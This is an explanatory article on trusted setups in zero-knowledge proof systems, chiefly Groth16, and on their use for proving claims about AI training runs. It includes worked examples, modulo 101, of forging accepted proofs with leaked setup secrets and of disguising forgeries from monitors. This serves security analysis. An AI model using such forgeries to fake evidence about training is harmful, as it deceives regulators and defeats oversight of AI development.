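# Trusted setup in proof systems and the risk of setup compromise for verifiable AI training

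## Proof systems, reference strings and claims about training

A trusted setup computes public parameters for a cryptographic proof system from secret random numbers, and relies on someone destroying those numbers afterwards. Proof systems let one party convince another that a computation ran correctly, and checking the proof often takes far less computing than repeating the work. The theory dates from the 1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true. Cryptocurrencies brought such proofs into practical use in the 2010s, and researchers have since applied them to machine learning, including model training.

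Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model on a particular licensed dataset and stayed below a legal limit on computing power. A regulator could check both claims by repeating the run with the same data, code and random seeds, then comparing the resulting weights (the numbers in the model that training adjusts). But this takes as much computation as the original run, and the developer must hand over what it most wants to keep secret. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The developer publishes a proof with its claim, and anyone can run a program that accepts or rejects the proof. Their examples were a lender accused of neglecting fairness in its credit model and a company accused of stealing someone else's model.

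### Provers, verifiers and four guarantees

Cryptographers call the developer in this example the prover and the regulator the verifier. The claim is the statement, and the private information that makes it true is the witness. ZKProof, a community that writes reference documents for the field, distinguishes the statement from the instance, which is the data that both sides hold. For a training run, the instance contains short fingerprints of the dataset and the weights, and can also include the training recipe. The witness contains the dataset, the weights and the intermediate values computed during training.

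*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), which introduced the proof system now known as Groth16, contains the usual definitions of the four guarantees that matter.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier, so a developer that followed its claimed training recipe gets its proof accepted.

Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. For example, a developer that ran half of the stated training steps cannot pass the run off as complete. For the short proofs discussed here, this guarantee holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power. Specialists call such systems "arguments", though most people call them "proofs" too.

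Knowledge soundness is stronger than soundness. It requires that whenever a prover produces an accepted proof, an efficient algorithm with full access to the prover's internal state, including its random choices, could compute a valid witness. A developer who produces an accepted proof must therefore hold a dataset and weights that fit the claim.

Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the regulator learns no training example and no weight. The formal definition requires a simulator, an algorithm that produces proofs without the witness that look the same as real ones. If someone who has never seen the weights can produce an equally good proof, then a real proof cannot be leaking the weights. But if anyone could run the simulator, a cheating prover could use it to forge proofs, which would destroy soundness. The simulator therefore needs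 an advantage that ordinary provers lack, which in Groth's definition is a secret trapdoor that the setup algorithm outputs together with the public parameters.

### Commitments

The fingerprints in the instance are commitments, short values that each fix a piece of data without revealing it. A developer can make one by attaching a random string to the dataset and publishing a hash of the result, which is a fixed-length digest from a function that nobody knows how to reverse. Garg and colleagues need the commitments to be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce a different dataset that matches or swap the model after the proof. They also need them to be hiding, so that the published values do not leak what the proof conceals.

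Commitments also make plain soundness too weak for training. A hash maps a terabyte of data to perhaps 32 bytes, so an enormous number of possible files share each hash value, even though nobody can find two of them. For any two commitments, even two strings of random bytes, there is almost certainly a dataset that matches the first and, when used for training, produces weights that match the second. A merely sound proof that such a dataset and weights exist would therefore be useless to the regulator. The regulator needs evidence that the developer knows them, which knowledge soundness provides.

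Once the commitments are public, other proofs can refer to them. Garg and colleagues mention a proof that a particular answer came from the committed model, and a proof that the committed dataset contains particular examples.

### The arithmetic behind short proofs

In most proof systems, the prover first translates the program into a circuit, a list of multiplication constraints over a finite field. The relevant fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p. If p = 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6. Division also works, so 1/3 = 5 because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1. Practical systems built on pairings use primes of roughly 250 bits.

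Training uses fractions, so the prover scales them up to whole numbers. With four binary digits after the point, 0.75 becomes 12 and 0.5 becomes 8. Their product, 96, includes the scaling factor of 16 twice, so the prover has to divide by 16 to get 6, the code for 0.375. This division with rounding, called truncation, is not a field operation, and a circuit needs extra constraints to express it. Garg and colleagues note that truncation must follow each multiplication, and they count it among the reasons ordinary proof systems struggle with training.

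The shortest proofs also depend on computing with numbers that nobody can see. The method uses a group, here a set of points on an elliptic curve with a rule for adding them, and a fixed public point G in that group. A number s is hidden as [s], the sum of s copies of G. Computing [s] from s is fast, but recovering s from [s] is infeasible on ordinary computers, provided that the group is well chosen and s is too unpredictable to guess.

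Anyone can add two hidden numbers, since [a] + [b] = [a + b], and multiply a hidden number by a known one, since adding five copies of [a] gives [5a]. But as far as is known, nobody can compute [ab] from [a] and [b].

A pairing partly fills that gap. It is a function e that takes one point from each of two groups and returns an element of a third. Write [a]₁ and [b]₂ for numbers hidden in the first and second groups, and H for the second group's fixed point. The value e([a]₁, [b]₂) depends only on the product ab, so a verifier who sees only the hidden forms can check whether c = ab by testing whether e([a]₁, [b]₂) = e([c]₁, H). This checks only one multiplication, because the output lies in the third group and the pairing cannot take it as an input. The designer of a proof system therefore has to reduce the verifier's whole test to equations that multiply at most two hidden numbers together.

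### Why a one-message proof needs shared parameters

Regulators are interested in proofs that consist of a single message. The developer posts the proof on a website, and anyone can check it, even years later, without asking the developer any questions. Single-message zero-knowledge proofs face an old obstacle, which Rothblum (2019) explains briefly in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge*.

If such a proof needed no parameters, anyone could check the developer's claim without the developer's help. Zero knowledge guarantees a simulator that works from the public statement alone, so anyone could run it on the developer's statement about its two commitments and give the output to the verifier's program. If the statement is true, the simulated proof looks like a real one and the program accepts. If the statement is false, soundness means that the program rejects practically every proof, including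 this one. Zero-knowledge proofs without parameters can therefore exist only for claims that a computer could decide quickly on its own, and those claims don't need a proof.

One of two ways to avoid this problem is interaction, in which the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. *Lower Bounds for Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge* (Wee, 2007) cites a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren that such proofs need at least three messages to meet the standard definition of zero knowledge. Interaction is awkward for claims about training because every regulator, customer and auditor would need a separate exchange with the developer.

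The other way is to use a reference string, a set of public parameters that prover and verifier share before anyone makes a proof. Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali introduced it in 1988. With a reference string, the simulator outputs the string and the proof together, and can choose the string to suit the proof. Rothblum shows why the argument above then fails. Soundness guarantees that the verifier rejects false statements only when the string comes from an honest setup. When the simulator makes up the string, the verifier's program may accept false statements as well as true ones.

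### Random strings and structured strings

Reference strings come in two kinds, and most of the risk of setup compromise follows from the difference. The original kind is uniformly random. Wee distinguishes this "common random string" from the looser "common reference string", which a setup may draw from any efficiently sampleable distribution. Anyone can derive a common random string by hashing a public phrase, which involves no secret, and a verifier can quickly repeat the derivation. Cryptographers call a proof system transparent when its public parameters involve no secret.

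The second sort is a structured reference string, which a setup computes from secret numbers and which therefore has a hidden algebraic pattern. Meiklejohn (2021), in *An Evolution of Models for Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives the standard example, which in bracket notation reads

G, [s], [s²], [s³], …, [sⁿ]

for a single secret s. The pattern is useful because of polynomials. Given a polynomial f with known coefficients, anyone can scale and add the listed points to obtain [f(s)], the value of f at a place nobody can see. If two polynomials of degree at most n differ, they agree at no more than n of the p possible places. When n is a billion and p has 250 bits, a comparison at one random hidden place exposes a false equation almost without fail, as long as the prover does not know which place it is.

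A hash function can't produce this list. It could produce a random point, which equals [s] for some s that nobody knows, but then nobody could compute [s²], since that means multiplying a hidden number by itself. To write down the list, someone has to know s, or several people have to hold pieces of it, at least for a while. The number s and any such pieces are the setup secrets. A trusted setup is any procedure that makes a structured reference string and relies on the setup secrets being destroyed.

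Anyone who keeps the setup secrets, which engineers call toxic waste, can prove false statements that the verifier will accept. In Groth's definition, these secrets make up the trapdoor, and the simulator uses the trapdoor to produce a proof of a statement without a witness. Soundness does not rule this out, because its definition gives the attacker the reference string but not the trapdoor. Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues (2018) point out in *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* that a trapdoor meant for a hypothetical simulator subverts the system if a real party knows it, and that it is hard to argue that the party who ran the setup does not. In a cryptocurrency, Meiklejohn notes, that party could spend coins it does not have. In the regulator's case, it could prove that a training run took place when it did not.

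Designers accept this danger to get short proofs. A SNARK is a short non-interactive proof that the prover knows data satisfying a stated computation. Meiklejohn observed in 2021 that all known constant-size SNARKs required a structured reference string. A Groth16 proof, for example, is three group elements long regardless of the size of the circuit.

### What a proof of training is

Garg and colleagues start from a public learning algorithm C that takes data and randomness and returns a model:

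model = C(data, rand)

The randomness covers choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Treating it as an input makes training deterministic, so each pair of data and randomness leads to exactly one model. A proof of training consists of three algorithms. Commit takes the data and the randomness and returns a commitment σ. Prove takes the same inputs and returns the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π. Verify takes σ, σ′ and π, and accepts or rejects.

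Correctness, usually called completeness, requires Verify to accept every honest run. Soundness requires that, for a commitment σ to given data and randomness, no efficient adversary can get Verify to accept a model other than the one C produces from them. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that imitates σ, σ′ and π without any of the inputs. If training takes time T, the proof's length must grow more slowly than T, and the prover's work may grow no faster than T log T. Verification may take time proportional to T.

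The definition contains no setup algorithm. The builder's choice of proof system determines whether a proof of training depends on setup secrets.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable training from verifiable testing, which certifies a reported score, and from verifiable inference, which certifies a single output. A proof of training does not show that the model is safe, accurate or fair, because a faithful run of a bad training recipe also produces a valid proof. It also does not show that the model answering the public's questions is the committed one, which requires a proof of inference against the same commitment.

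The data are also a weak spot. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish computational integrity, which assures that the claimed program produced the output, from data integrity, which assures that the inputs came from the claimed source. Even data integrity does not guarantee that the inputs are true. Garg and colleagues assume that the trainer formed the commitment to data and randomness honestly. For verifiers who want more assurance, they suggest signatures from the data's source, and they let the verifier supply the randomness so that the developer cannot pick a favorable seed.

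The compute limit from the opening example needs the most care. The recipe fixes the architecture, batch size and number of steps, so a regulator can work out how many operations the proved run required. That figure excludes any compute used to produce the starting weights or the training data. A developer could start from the weights of an earlier, undeclared run, or train on text written by a much larger model, and the proof would still be valid. A recipe that derives the starting weights from a seed the regulator supplies closes the first loophole. For the second, the regulator would have to establish where the data came from by other means.

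## How Groth16's setup produces its public parameters

Before a developer can prove anything about a training run, someone has to turn the training recipe into public parameters, and the method depends on the proof system. This section examines Groth16 because its proofs are among the shortest known, many deployed systems use it, and its parameters encode the whole program. The setup, which Groth described in 2016, takes a circuit and five secret random numbers. It outputs a reference string of elliptic curve points, which contains a proving key for the developer and a much smaller verification key for everyone else.

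A model with a single weight is enough to follow every number. The model predicts x·w from an input x, and the correct answer is y. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate 1, replaces w by

w′ = w − (x·w − y)·x

For x = 2, y = 5 and w = 3, the prediction is 6, the error is 1, and the new weight is 3 − 1·2 = 1. This step makes the model worse, because it now predicts 2 when the answer is 5, but a proof of the step will still verify.

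### From a training step to constraints

Each Groth16 constraint states that one weighted sum of values, multiplied by another weighted sum, equals a third. Engineers call a list of such constraints a rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS. Multiplying two values costs a constraint, while additions are free because they fit inside the sums. The training step needs two constraints, with the prediction p as an intermediate value:

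x · w = p

(p − y) · x = w − w′

All arithmetic is modulo 101, which keeps the numbers small enough to check by hand. For example, −1 equals 100. The public values are x = 2, y = 5, w = 3 and w′ = 1, and the only private value is p = 6.

Anyone can compute p from x and w, so the example keeps nothing secret. Real systems replace x, y, and often the weights with commitments. The data then become private values, and the circuit needs constraints that recompute each commitment from the private data and compare it with the public one. Without those constraints, a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Short commitments also save work for the verifier, who has to multiply one curve point for every public value. The blog post *Groth16* also mentions letting the verifier check the proof against a commitment to the public values without seeing the values themselves.

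### From constraints to polynomials

A real training circuit has too many constraints for the verifier to check one at a time, so the next step combines them into a single equation between polynomials.

First the setup lists the values, starting with a constant 1 that lets constraints contain fixed numbers: a₀ = 1, a₁ = x, a₂ = y, a₃ = w, a₄ = w′ and a₅ = p. It also assigns each constraint a different number, here 1 and 2. Then it records each value's coefficient in the left factor of each constraint. For example, y has coefficient 0 in the left factor of the first constraint and −1 in that of the second. The polynomial u₂(X) = 1 − X encodes both coefficients, because it equals 0 at X = 1 and −1 at X = 2.

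The polynomials v₀ to v₅ do the same for the right factors, and w₀ to w₅ for the results. (Groth's third family shares its letter with the weight, but the polynomials always have a number attached.)

| i | Value | aᵢ | uᵢ(X) | vᵢ(X) | wᵢ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x | 2 | 2 − X | X − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | y | 5 | 1 − X | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | w | 3 | 0 | 2 − X | X − 1 |
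| 4 | w′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − X |
| 5 | p | 6 | X − 1 | 0 | 2 − X |

This table, apart from the column of aᵢ, describes the circuit and contains nothing about a particular run. The developer brings in the run by multiplying each polynomial by its value and adding up the columns:

U(X) = 3 − X, V(X) = 4 − X, W(X) = 10 − 4X

At X = 1 these give 2 · 3 = 6, which is the first constraint. At X = 2 they give 1 · 2 = 2, which is the second. Both constraints hold exactly when U·V − W equals zero at 1 and at 2. That is the same as saying that U·V − W is a multiple of the target polynomial t(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2), so there must be a quotient polynomial h with

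U(X) · V(X) = W(X) + h(X) · t(X)

In the example, U·V − W = X² − 3X + 2, which is exactly t(X), so h = 1. If the developer instead claims that the new weight is 0, the difference becomes (X − 1)(X − 3). This is zero at 1 but not at 2, where the false claim breaks the second constraint, so no quotient h exists.

Groth calls the collection of polynomials a quadratic arithmetic program and credits the idea to Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova. With n constraints, there are n points and t has degree n, but there is still only one equation.

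### From polynomials to keys

Two different polynomials almost never agree at a hidden random point, so the verifier needs to test the equation at only one such point, called τ (Groth writes x). The setup picks τ and four more secrets, α, β, γ and δ. The example uses τ = 5, α = 3, β = 4, γ = 1 and δ = 7. A real setup draws each from roughly 2²⁵⁰ possible values.

For each value in the list, the setup then computes one number that combines all three of its polynomials at τ:

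Kᵢ = β·uᵢ(τ) + α·vᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ)

For p, the polynomials' values at 5 are u₅ = 4, v₅ = 0 and w₅ = −3, so K₅ = 4·4 + 3·0 − 3 = 13. K₀ to K₄ are 0, 0, −16, −5 and −4. The setup divides the K of each public value by γ and the K of each private value by δ. Dividing by 7 modulo 101 means multiplying by 29, because 7 · 29 = 203 = 2·101 + 1. So K₅/δ is 13 · 29 = 377, which is 74 modulo 101.

The setup hides all these results in curve points, which it publishes. The keys contain the following, written in bracket notation with subscripts for the two groups.

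| Key | Published points | Numbers hidden in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | [α]₁, [β]₁, [β]₂, [δ]₁, [δ]₂ | 3, 4, 4, 7, 7 |
| Proving | [τⁱ]₁ and [τⁱ]₂ for i from 0 to n − 1 | 1 and 5 in each group |
| Proving | [Kᵢ/δ]₁ for each private value | 74 |
| Proving | [τⁱ·t(τ)/δ]₁ for i from 0 to n − 2 | 12/7 = 45 |
| Verification | [α]₁, [β]₂, [γ]₂, [δ]₂ | 3, 4, 1, 7 |
| Verification | [Kᵢ/γ]₁ for the constant and each public value | 0, 0, −16, −5, −4 |

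K₀ is 0 because neither constraint uses the constant. K₁, the entry for x, is 0 because β·u₁(τ) and α·v₁(τ) happen to cancel. So the verifier's check doesn't depend on x, and a proof for x = 2 would pass for any other x. Such cancellations are common with only 101 possible numbers, but with 2²⁵⁰ they are so unlikely that designers can disregard them.

For a circuit with n constraints and m values besides the constant, Groth counts m + 2n + 3 points in the first group and n + 3 in the second, or 12 and 5 in the example. With a billion constraints and a billion values, the string has about three billion points in the first group and one billion in the second. At 32 and 64 bytes per point, the usual compressed sizes on a common curve, it takes up about 160 gigabytes. Nearly all of that is the proving key. The verification key grows only with the number of public values, so it stays small for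 a long training run whose statement consists of a few commitments.

### The proof and the check

A proof consists of three numbers hidden in curve points. Leaving out the random blinding that gives zero knowledge, they are

A = α + U(τ)

B = β + V(τ)

C = (sum of aᵢ·Kᵢ over the private values + h(τ)·t(τ)) / δ

In the example, A = 3 + (3 − 5) = 1 and B = 4 + (4 − 5) = 3. For C, the developer uses the points for 74 and 45, and 6·74 + 1·45 = 489, which leaves remainder 85.

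The developer never learns τ or any other secret. Since U(X) = 3 − X, it computes [A]₁ from the published points as [α]₁ + 3·[1]₁ − [τ]₁. For the quotient h, it finds the coefficients by polynomial division and uses them to combine the published points for τⁱ·t(τ)/δ.

The verifier first adds up the public side, using the verification key:

D = sum of aᵢ·Kᵢ/γ over the constant and the public values

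Here D = 5·(−16) + 3·(−5) + 1·(−4) = −99. Then the verifier tests whether

A·B = α·β + D·γ + C·δ

The left side is 1·3 = 3. The right side is 12 − 99 + 85·7 = 508 = 5·101 + 3, which is also 3 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

For an honest proof, the left side of the verification equation expands to α·β + α·V(τ) + β·U(τ) + U(τ)·V(τ). By the polynomial equation, the last product equals W(τ) + h(τ)·t(τ). The terms α·V(τ) + β·U(τ) + W(τ) are the sum of all the aᵢ·Kᵢ. The public part of that sum is D·γ, and the private part plus h(τ)·t(τ) is C·δ. The left side therefore equals α·β + D·γ + C·δ, so the proof always passes.

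The verifier has only the hidden forms, so it runs the test with pairings:

e([A]₁, [B]₂) = e([α]₁, [β]₂) + e([D]₁, [γ]₂) + e([C]₁, [δ]₂)

The plus sign stands for the rule that combines elements of the third group. The first term on the right is the same for every proof, so the verifier can compute it once and then needs three pairings per proof. *Groth16* gives a verification time of 1.2 milliseconds.

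Two of the proof's three points, A and C, lie in the first group, and B lies in the second. On BN254, the usual curve in practice, the proof takes 128 bytes, according to zkSecurity's *Groth16, Intuitively*. On the newer curve BLS12-381, it takes 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes. Groth also proved that no system of this type can work with a single group element, and left open whether two are enough. Groth16's proofs are no longer the smallest in bits. *Polymath* (Lipmaa, 2024) presents a system whose proofs take 1,408 bits on BLS12-381, and 1,792 bits, compared with Groth16's 3,072, on a curve with a higher security level. Lipmaa's system has larger parameters and a slower prover than Groth16, and it still needs a trusted setup.

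### What each secret prevents

Because τ is secret, the prover cannot tailor its polynomials to the test. Someone who knew τ could replace the quotient polynomial with a single number that balances the equation at τ, and the false claim w′ = 0 would pass.

Hiding τ alone does not force the prover to use the polynomials. Without the other secrets, the verifier would only check whether A·B = C. As RareSkills' *Groth16 Explained* notes, a prover could then pick any numbers with the right product, such as 2, 3 and 6, and hide them in points. A prover could also use the polynomials but give the same variable different values in different places. In the example, p is the result of the first constraint and also appears in the left factor of the second. If a developer used 6 in the first place and 7 in the second, the second constraint would become (7 − 5)·2 = 3 − w′, and the developer could claim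 a new weight of −1.

α and β prevent this. Groth assumes that a prover can only add the published points and multiply them by numbers it knows. Since the prover doesn't know the secrets, the verification equation will hold, except by extraordinary luck, only if it holds for every choice of secrets. The two sides must therefore match term by term. The right side contains α·β, so A has to contain α and B has to contain β. Their product then also contains α times whatever else is in B, and β times whatever else is in A. Only the points made from Kᵢ can balance these terms on the right side, and each of those points combines uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ in fixed proportions. Using Kᵢ six times supplies all three polynomials six times, so the same value of p must appear everywhere.

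The restriction on provers is an assumption, so the security proof does not rule out an attack that exploits some special feature of the curve. The security proof also assumes that the secrets stay unknown. A prover who knows them can solve the equation with ordinary arithmetic, and the comparison of terms no longer applies.

γ and δ keep the public side of the equation apart from the private side. Suppose that both were 1, so that the check became A·B = α·β + D + C. The honest C would be 6·13 + 12 = 90. A developer who wanted to claim a new weight of 0 could start from this honest proof. With w′ = 0, D changes from −99 to −95, so the equation is off by 4. The developer fixes this by adding K₄ = −4 to C, which makes it 86. The right side is 12 − 95 + 86 = 3 again, and the verifier accepts a weight that the training step did not produce. In practice the developer would do this with the published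 point for K₄, and would not need any secret. When δ is random and unknown, C has to consist of points divided by δ, and the setup never publishes K₄/δ.

One unknown separator is enough, so the example is sound in principle with γ = 1. RareSkills notes that Zcash's Sapling setup, and others modeled on it, left γ at 1 and randomized only δ. In *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model*, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) had changed Groth's reference string, adding points to make a joint setup easier. They proved that their version keeps knowledge soundness under the same kind of restriction on provers. Lipmaa counts four secrets in their version and has reduced the number to two.

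Zero knowledge comes from two further random numbers, r and s, which the developer picks afresh for each proof. Without them, anyone who could guess the private values could compute the proof for that guess and compare. The blinded proof is

A = α + U(τ) + r·δ

B = β + V(τ) + s·δ

C = unblinded C + s·A + r·B − r·s·δ

With r = 2 and s = 3, the example gives A = 15, B = 24 and C = 35, and both sides of the check equal 57. Other values of r and s also work, so the same training step has a vast number of valid proofs. Outsiders can also make new proofs from old ones, for instance by replacing A and B with −A and −B, which leaves their product unchanged. This doesn't let anyone prove a new claim, but it means a registry of training runs could not use the proof itself as a unique identifier.

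### Which parameters depend on the circuit

The powers of τ and the points for α and β are the same for every circuit of a given size, but the numbers Kᵢ and t(τ) depend on the constraints. *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, uses the version without γ and divides the reference string accordingly. The circuit-independent part contains, in both groups, the powers of τ up to τ²ⁿ⁻² and the products α·τⁱ and β·τⁱ for i up to n − 1. The circuit-specific part contains δ, the points Kᵢ/δ for the private values, and the points τⁱ·t(τ)/δ.

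For the one-weight model, the circuit-independent part hides τ = 5, τ² = 25, α = 3, α·τ = 15, β = 4 and β·τ = 20, along with 1. Once this part exists, anyone can derive a first version of the circuit-specific part by scaling and adding points, without knowing a secret:

K₅ = (β·τ − β) + (2 − τ) = (20 − 4) + (2 − 5) = 13

t(τ) = τ² − 3τ + 2 = 25 − 15 + 2 = 12

The result is a usable set of keys with δ = 1. It isn't safe, because with γ gone and δ equal to 1 nothing separates the two sides, and the trick with K₄ works. So the setup needs a second phase. Someone picks a random δ, publishes [δ] in both groups, divides the other circuit-specific points by δ, and destroys δ. With δ = 7, this turns 13 into 74 and 12 into 45. (In practice many people contribute to each phase.)

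Now suppose the developer changes the learning rate from 1 to 2. The second constraint becomes 2(p − y)·x = w − w′, and u₅ doubles to 2(X − 1). K₅ is now 4·8 − 3 = 29, so the new proving key needs a point for 29/7 = 33. The old key has a point for 13/7 = 74, which differs by 16/7. The circuit-independent part provides a point for 16, [β·τ] − [β], but dividing it by δ requires knowing δ, and nobody does after a properly run setup. The developer can keep the first phase but has to derive the circuit-specific points again from the new constraints and have them randomized with a new δ. The verifier also needs a new key, because K₂, the entry for y, changes from −16 to −32.

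Any change to the constraints also requires a new setup. In a circuit written for one fixed training recipe, the constraints include the model architecture, batch size, number of steps and rounding rule. zkSecurity notes that a bug in the circuit also forces a new setup. If the corrected circuit is too large for the available powers of τ, the first phase must be repeated or extended as well. Different data or starting weights don't require a new setup, since they only change the values aᵢ. A designer can move some choices from the circuit into the values. For example, if the learning rate is a public value, one set of keys works for every learning rate, but the circuit needs one more constraint and one more private value for the gradient.

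Each Groth16 verification key is therefore specific to one circuit, and a regulator who accepts a proof under the wrong key has checked the wrong recipe. Kohlweiss and colleagues give a procedure for verifying the string that detects this error. Anyone with the circuit can derive the point for K₅ = 13 from the circuit-independent part, then use a pairing to test whether the values encoded in the published [K₅/δ]₁ and [δ]₂ multiply to the same number. In the example, 74 · 7 = 518, which leaves remainder 13 as required. The test doesn't require knowing δ, so it can't detect whether someone kept a copy.

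## Forging proofs with the setup secrets

Groth's argument for zero knowledge includes a method for using the setup secrets, τ, α, β, γ and δ, to produce accepted proofs of false claims.

### The simulator is a forger

Groth's simulator, which has to imitate real proofs without the witness, knows all five secrets. It picks any two numbers for A and B, then rearranges the verification equation to find the C that fits:

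C = (A·B − α·β − D·γ) / δ

Here D is the sum the verifier computes from the public values. The private values don't appear in the formula, so it works even when no valid witness exists.

Take the one-weight model again, with x = 2, y = 5 and w = 3. The training step really produces a new weight of 1, but a forger wants to claim 7. With w′ = 7, the public sum becomes

D = 5·(−16) + 3·(−5) + 7·(−4) = −123

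which leaves 79 modulo 101. Suppose the forger picks A = 3 and B = 4. Their product is 12, which cancels α·β = 12, so C has to be −79/7. Dividing by 7 means multiplying by 29, and −79 · 29 = −2291, which leaves 32. The verifier computes 3·4 = 12 on the left and 12 + 79 + 32·7 = 315 on the right. Since 315 = 3·101 + 12, the two sides agree and the verifier accepts a weight that no training step produced.

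Other choices of A and B also work. For example, A = 20 and B = 30 give C = 15, and both sides leave a remainder of 95 when divided by 101. Every choice of A and B has exactly one matching C, so even in this tiny field there are 101 · 101 = 10,201 forged proofs of this one false claim.

On a real curve, the forger hides the three numbers in points before publishing them. This takes a few curve operations, plus one for each public value, however large the circuit is, so forging a proof of a month of training takes a tiny fraction of a second. An honest developer has to process every constraint of the training run, which takes far more computation than the training did.

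duyuefeng0708, in *Break*, a public teaching notebook, runs a simplified form of this forgery, also modulo 101. The circuit there states that the prover knows a number with a given square. One of the exercises forges a proof for the square 50, and no whole number has a square that leaves 50 modulo 101. The forger in that exercise has no witness to hide, because none exists.

### Which of the secrets are enough

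A thief may get hold of only some of the secrets, for instance δ from the second phase of the setup but not τ, α and β from the first. (In the example, γ stays at 1.)

Someone who knows only δ can't use Groth's formula as it stands, because nobody has published a point for the product α·β. The forger can avoid needing one by starting from the published points for α and β and adding offsets. With A = α + 17 and B = β + 26, the product is

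A·B = α·β + 26·α + 17·β + 442

The term α·β now cancels against the same term in the verifier's equation. The forger can assemble the remaining sum, 26·α + 17·β + 442 − D, from published points, and only needs to know δ to divide the sum by it. Here the sum is 78 + 68 + 442 − 79 = 509, which reduces to 4, and 4/7 is 15. The proof is again 20, 30, 15, although this forger knows neither of the first two numbers.

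A thief who has τ, α and β can forge a proof even if the second phase went as intended and δ was destroyed. The formula requires dividing by δ, but the proving key already contains a point for t(τ)/δ, which hides 45 in the example. The thief knows τ, so they can compute t(5) = 12 and divide the point by 12. Since 1/12 is 59 modulo 101, the result hides 45 · 59 = 2655, which reduces to 29. This is 1/δ in hidden form. The thief knows every other number in the formula, and for A = 20 and B = 30 those numbers combine to 95 − 12 − 79 = 4. Multiplying the hidden 29 by 4 gives a hidden 15, which completes the proof.

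Care in one phase therefore can't make up for a compromise in the other. A first-phase compromise can affect more circuits, because many circuits can share the same τ, α and β, whereas δ belongs to one circuit.

The thief needs only τ, not all three first-phase secrets. The forger follows the honest recipe with p = 6, which gives U = 3 − X and V = 4 − X as before. With the false weight, W becomes 16 − 10X. No quotient polynomial exists, but at X = 5, U·V − W is 36 and t is 12, so the forger uses 36/12 = 3 in place of the quotient. Then A = 1, B = 3, and C = 6·74 + 3·45 = 579, which is 74 modulo 101. The right side of the check is 12 + 79 + 74·7 = 609, which is 3 modulo 101 and equals A·B. A forger who knows only δ can also include the 36 in C by using the published powers of τ, and this version of the attack works even if γ is secret.

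α and β are each enough too, though this is harder to see. Suppose a forger knows only that β = 4, and replaces U(X) = 3 − X in A with 4 − 2X. The change of 1 − X meets β in the product A·B and creates an unwanted term β·(1 − X). Anyone else would be stuck with it, because C is made of points divided by δ, and those contain β only in the fixed combinations Kᵢ. This forger knows that the unwanted term is simply 4 − 4X and can absorb it into the quotient:

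4·(1 − X) + (4 − 2X)(4 − X) − (16 − 10X) = 2X² − 6X + 4 = 2·t(X)

So h = 2, and the forger computes everything else from published points. The proof is A = 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, B = 3 and C = 6·74 + 2·45 = 534, which is 29 modulo 101. Both sides of the check equal 92 modulo 101. The trick works for any circuit, because the forger can choose the replacement's value separately at each constraint and has to make only one equation hold there. It fails if it requires dividing by zero, which is very unlikely in a large field. Someone who knows α can replace V in B the same way.

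Leaking γ does no harm, because the soundness proof by Bowe and colleagues covers the case where γ is publicly set to 1. duyuefeng0708 writes that any one of the five secrets lets a forger bypass the check, which is true of every secret except γ.

### Why nobody can spot a careful forgery

In an honest proof, the random values r and s make the numbers hidden in A and B uniformly random, and only one C satisfies the verification equation for a given A and B. The simulator also picks A and B at random and computes the C that satisfies the equation. Honest and simulated proofs therefore have the same distribution, so no one can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

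In the example, the honest proof of the true claim w′ = 1, with r = 2 and s = 3, was A = 15, B = 24 and C = 35. A simulator that happens to draw A = 15 and B = 24 computes C = (57 − 12 + 99)/7 = 35, which gives the same proof without using p. Even an investigator who obtained the setup secrets would learn nothing from the proof about who made it or how. Evidence of forgery has to come from outside the proof, for instance by showing that the claim is false.

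The forgery with A = 3 and B = 4 is an exception, because α = 3 and β = 4. The verification key contains the points for α and β, so anyone can compare them with the proof. An honest proof would contain both by chance about once in 2⁵⁰⁰ attempts. Attackers like this shortcut because they can copy two of the proof's three points from the key.

A forger can also disguise a forged proof without using any of the setup secrets. Halving A, doubling B and adding 2δ to it, and adding the old A to C turns the proof 3, 4, 32 into 52, 22, 35. Both sides of the check then leave a remainder of 33. A monitor that finds [α]₁ and [β]₂ in a proof has caught a forger, but their absence is very weak evidence that the proof is genuine.

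### What the secrets do not unlock

The setup secrets do not reveal other people's witnesses. Someone who holds all five can subtract α from A, but that leaves U(τ) + r·δ, and r is unknown. For every valid witness, exactly one pair of r and s gives the same A and B, and the equation then gives the same C, so the proof does not show which valid witness was used. A leaked setup therefore destroys the credibility of a developer's proofs but does not expose its dataset. This assumes that the setup computed the reference string as specified, because a malformed string can endanger privacy as well.

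The setup secrets also don't break a commitment made by hashing. A forger can prove that committed data led to committed weights when it did not, but can't find a second dataset with the same hash. If a court later orders the developer to open the commitments, the developer has to produce the files it committed to (if there ever were any), and rerunning the training would expose the false claim. Commitments built from the powers of τ lack this protection, because anyone who knows τ can open them to false values.

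### Veil Cash and Foom: a setup without its last step

In February 2026, two small cryptocurrency services lost their funds to forged Groth16 proofs. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes the attacks as the first known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits. Neither attacker had stolen a secret. The lack of known earlier cases is weak evidence that nobody has ever forged proofs with stolen secrets, since careful forgeries would look like ordinary proofs.

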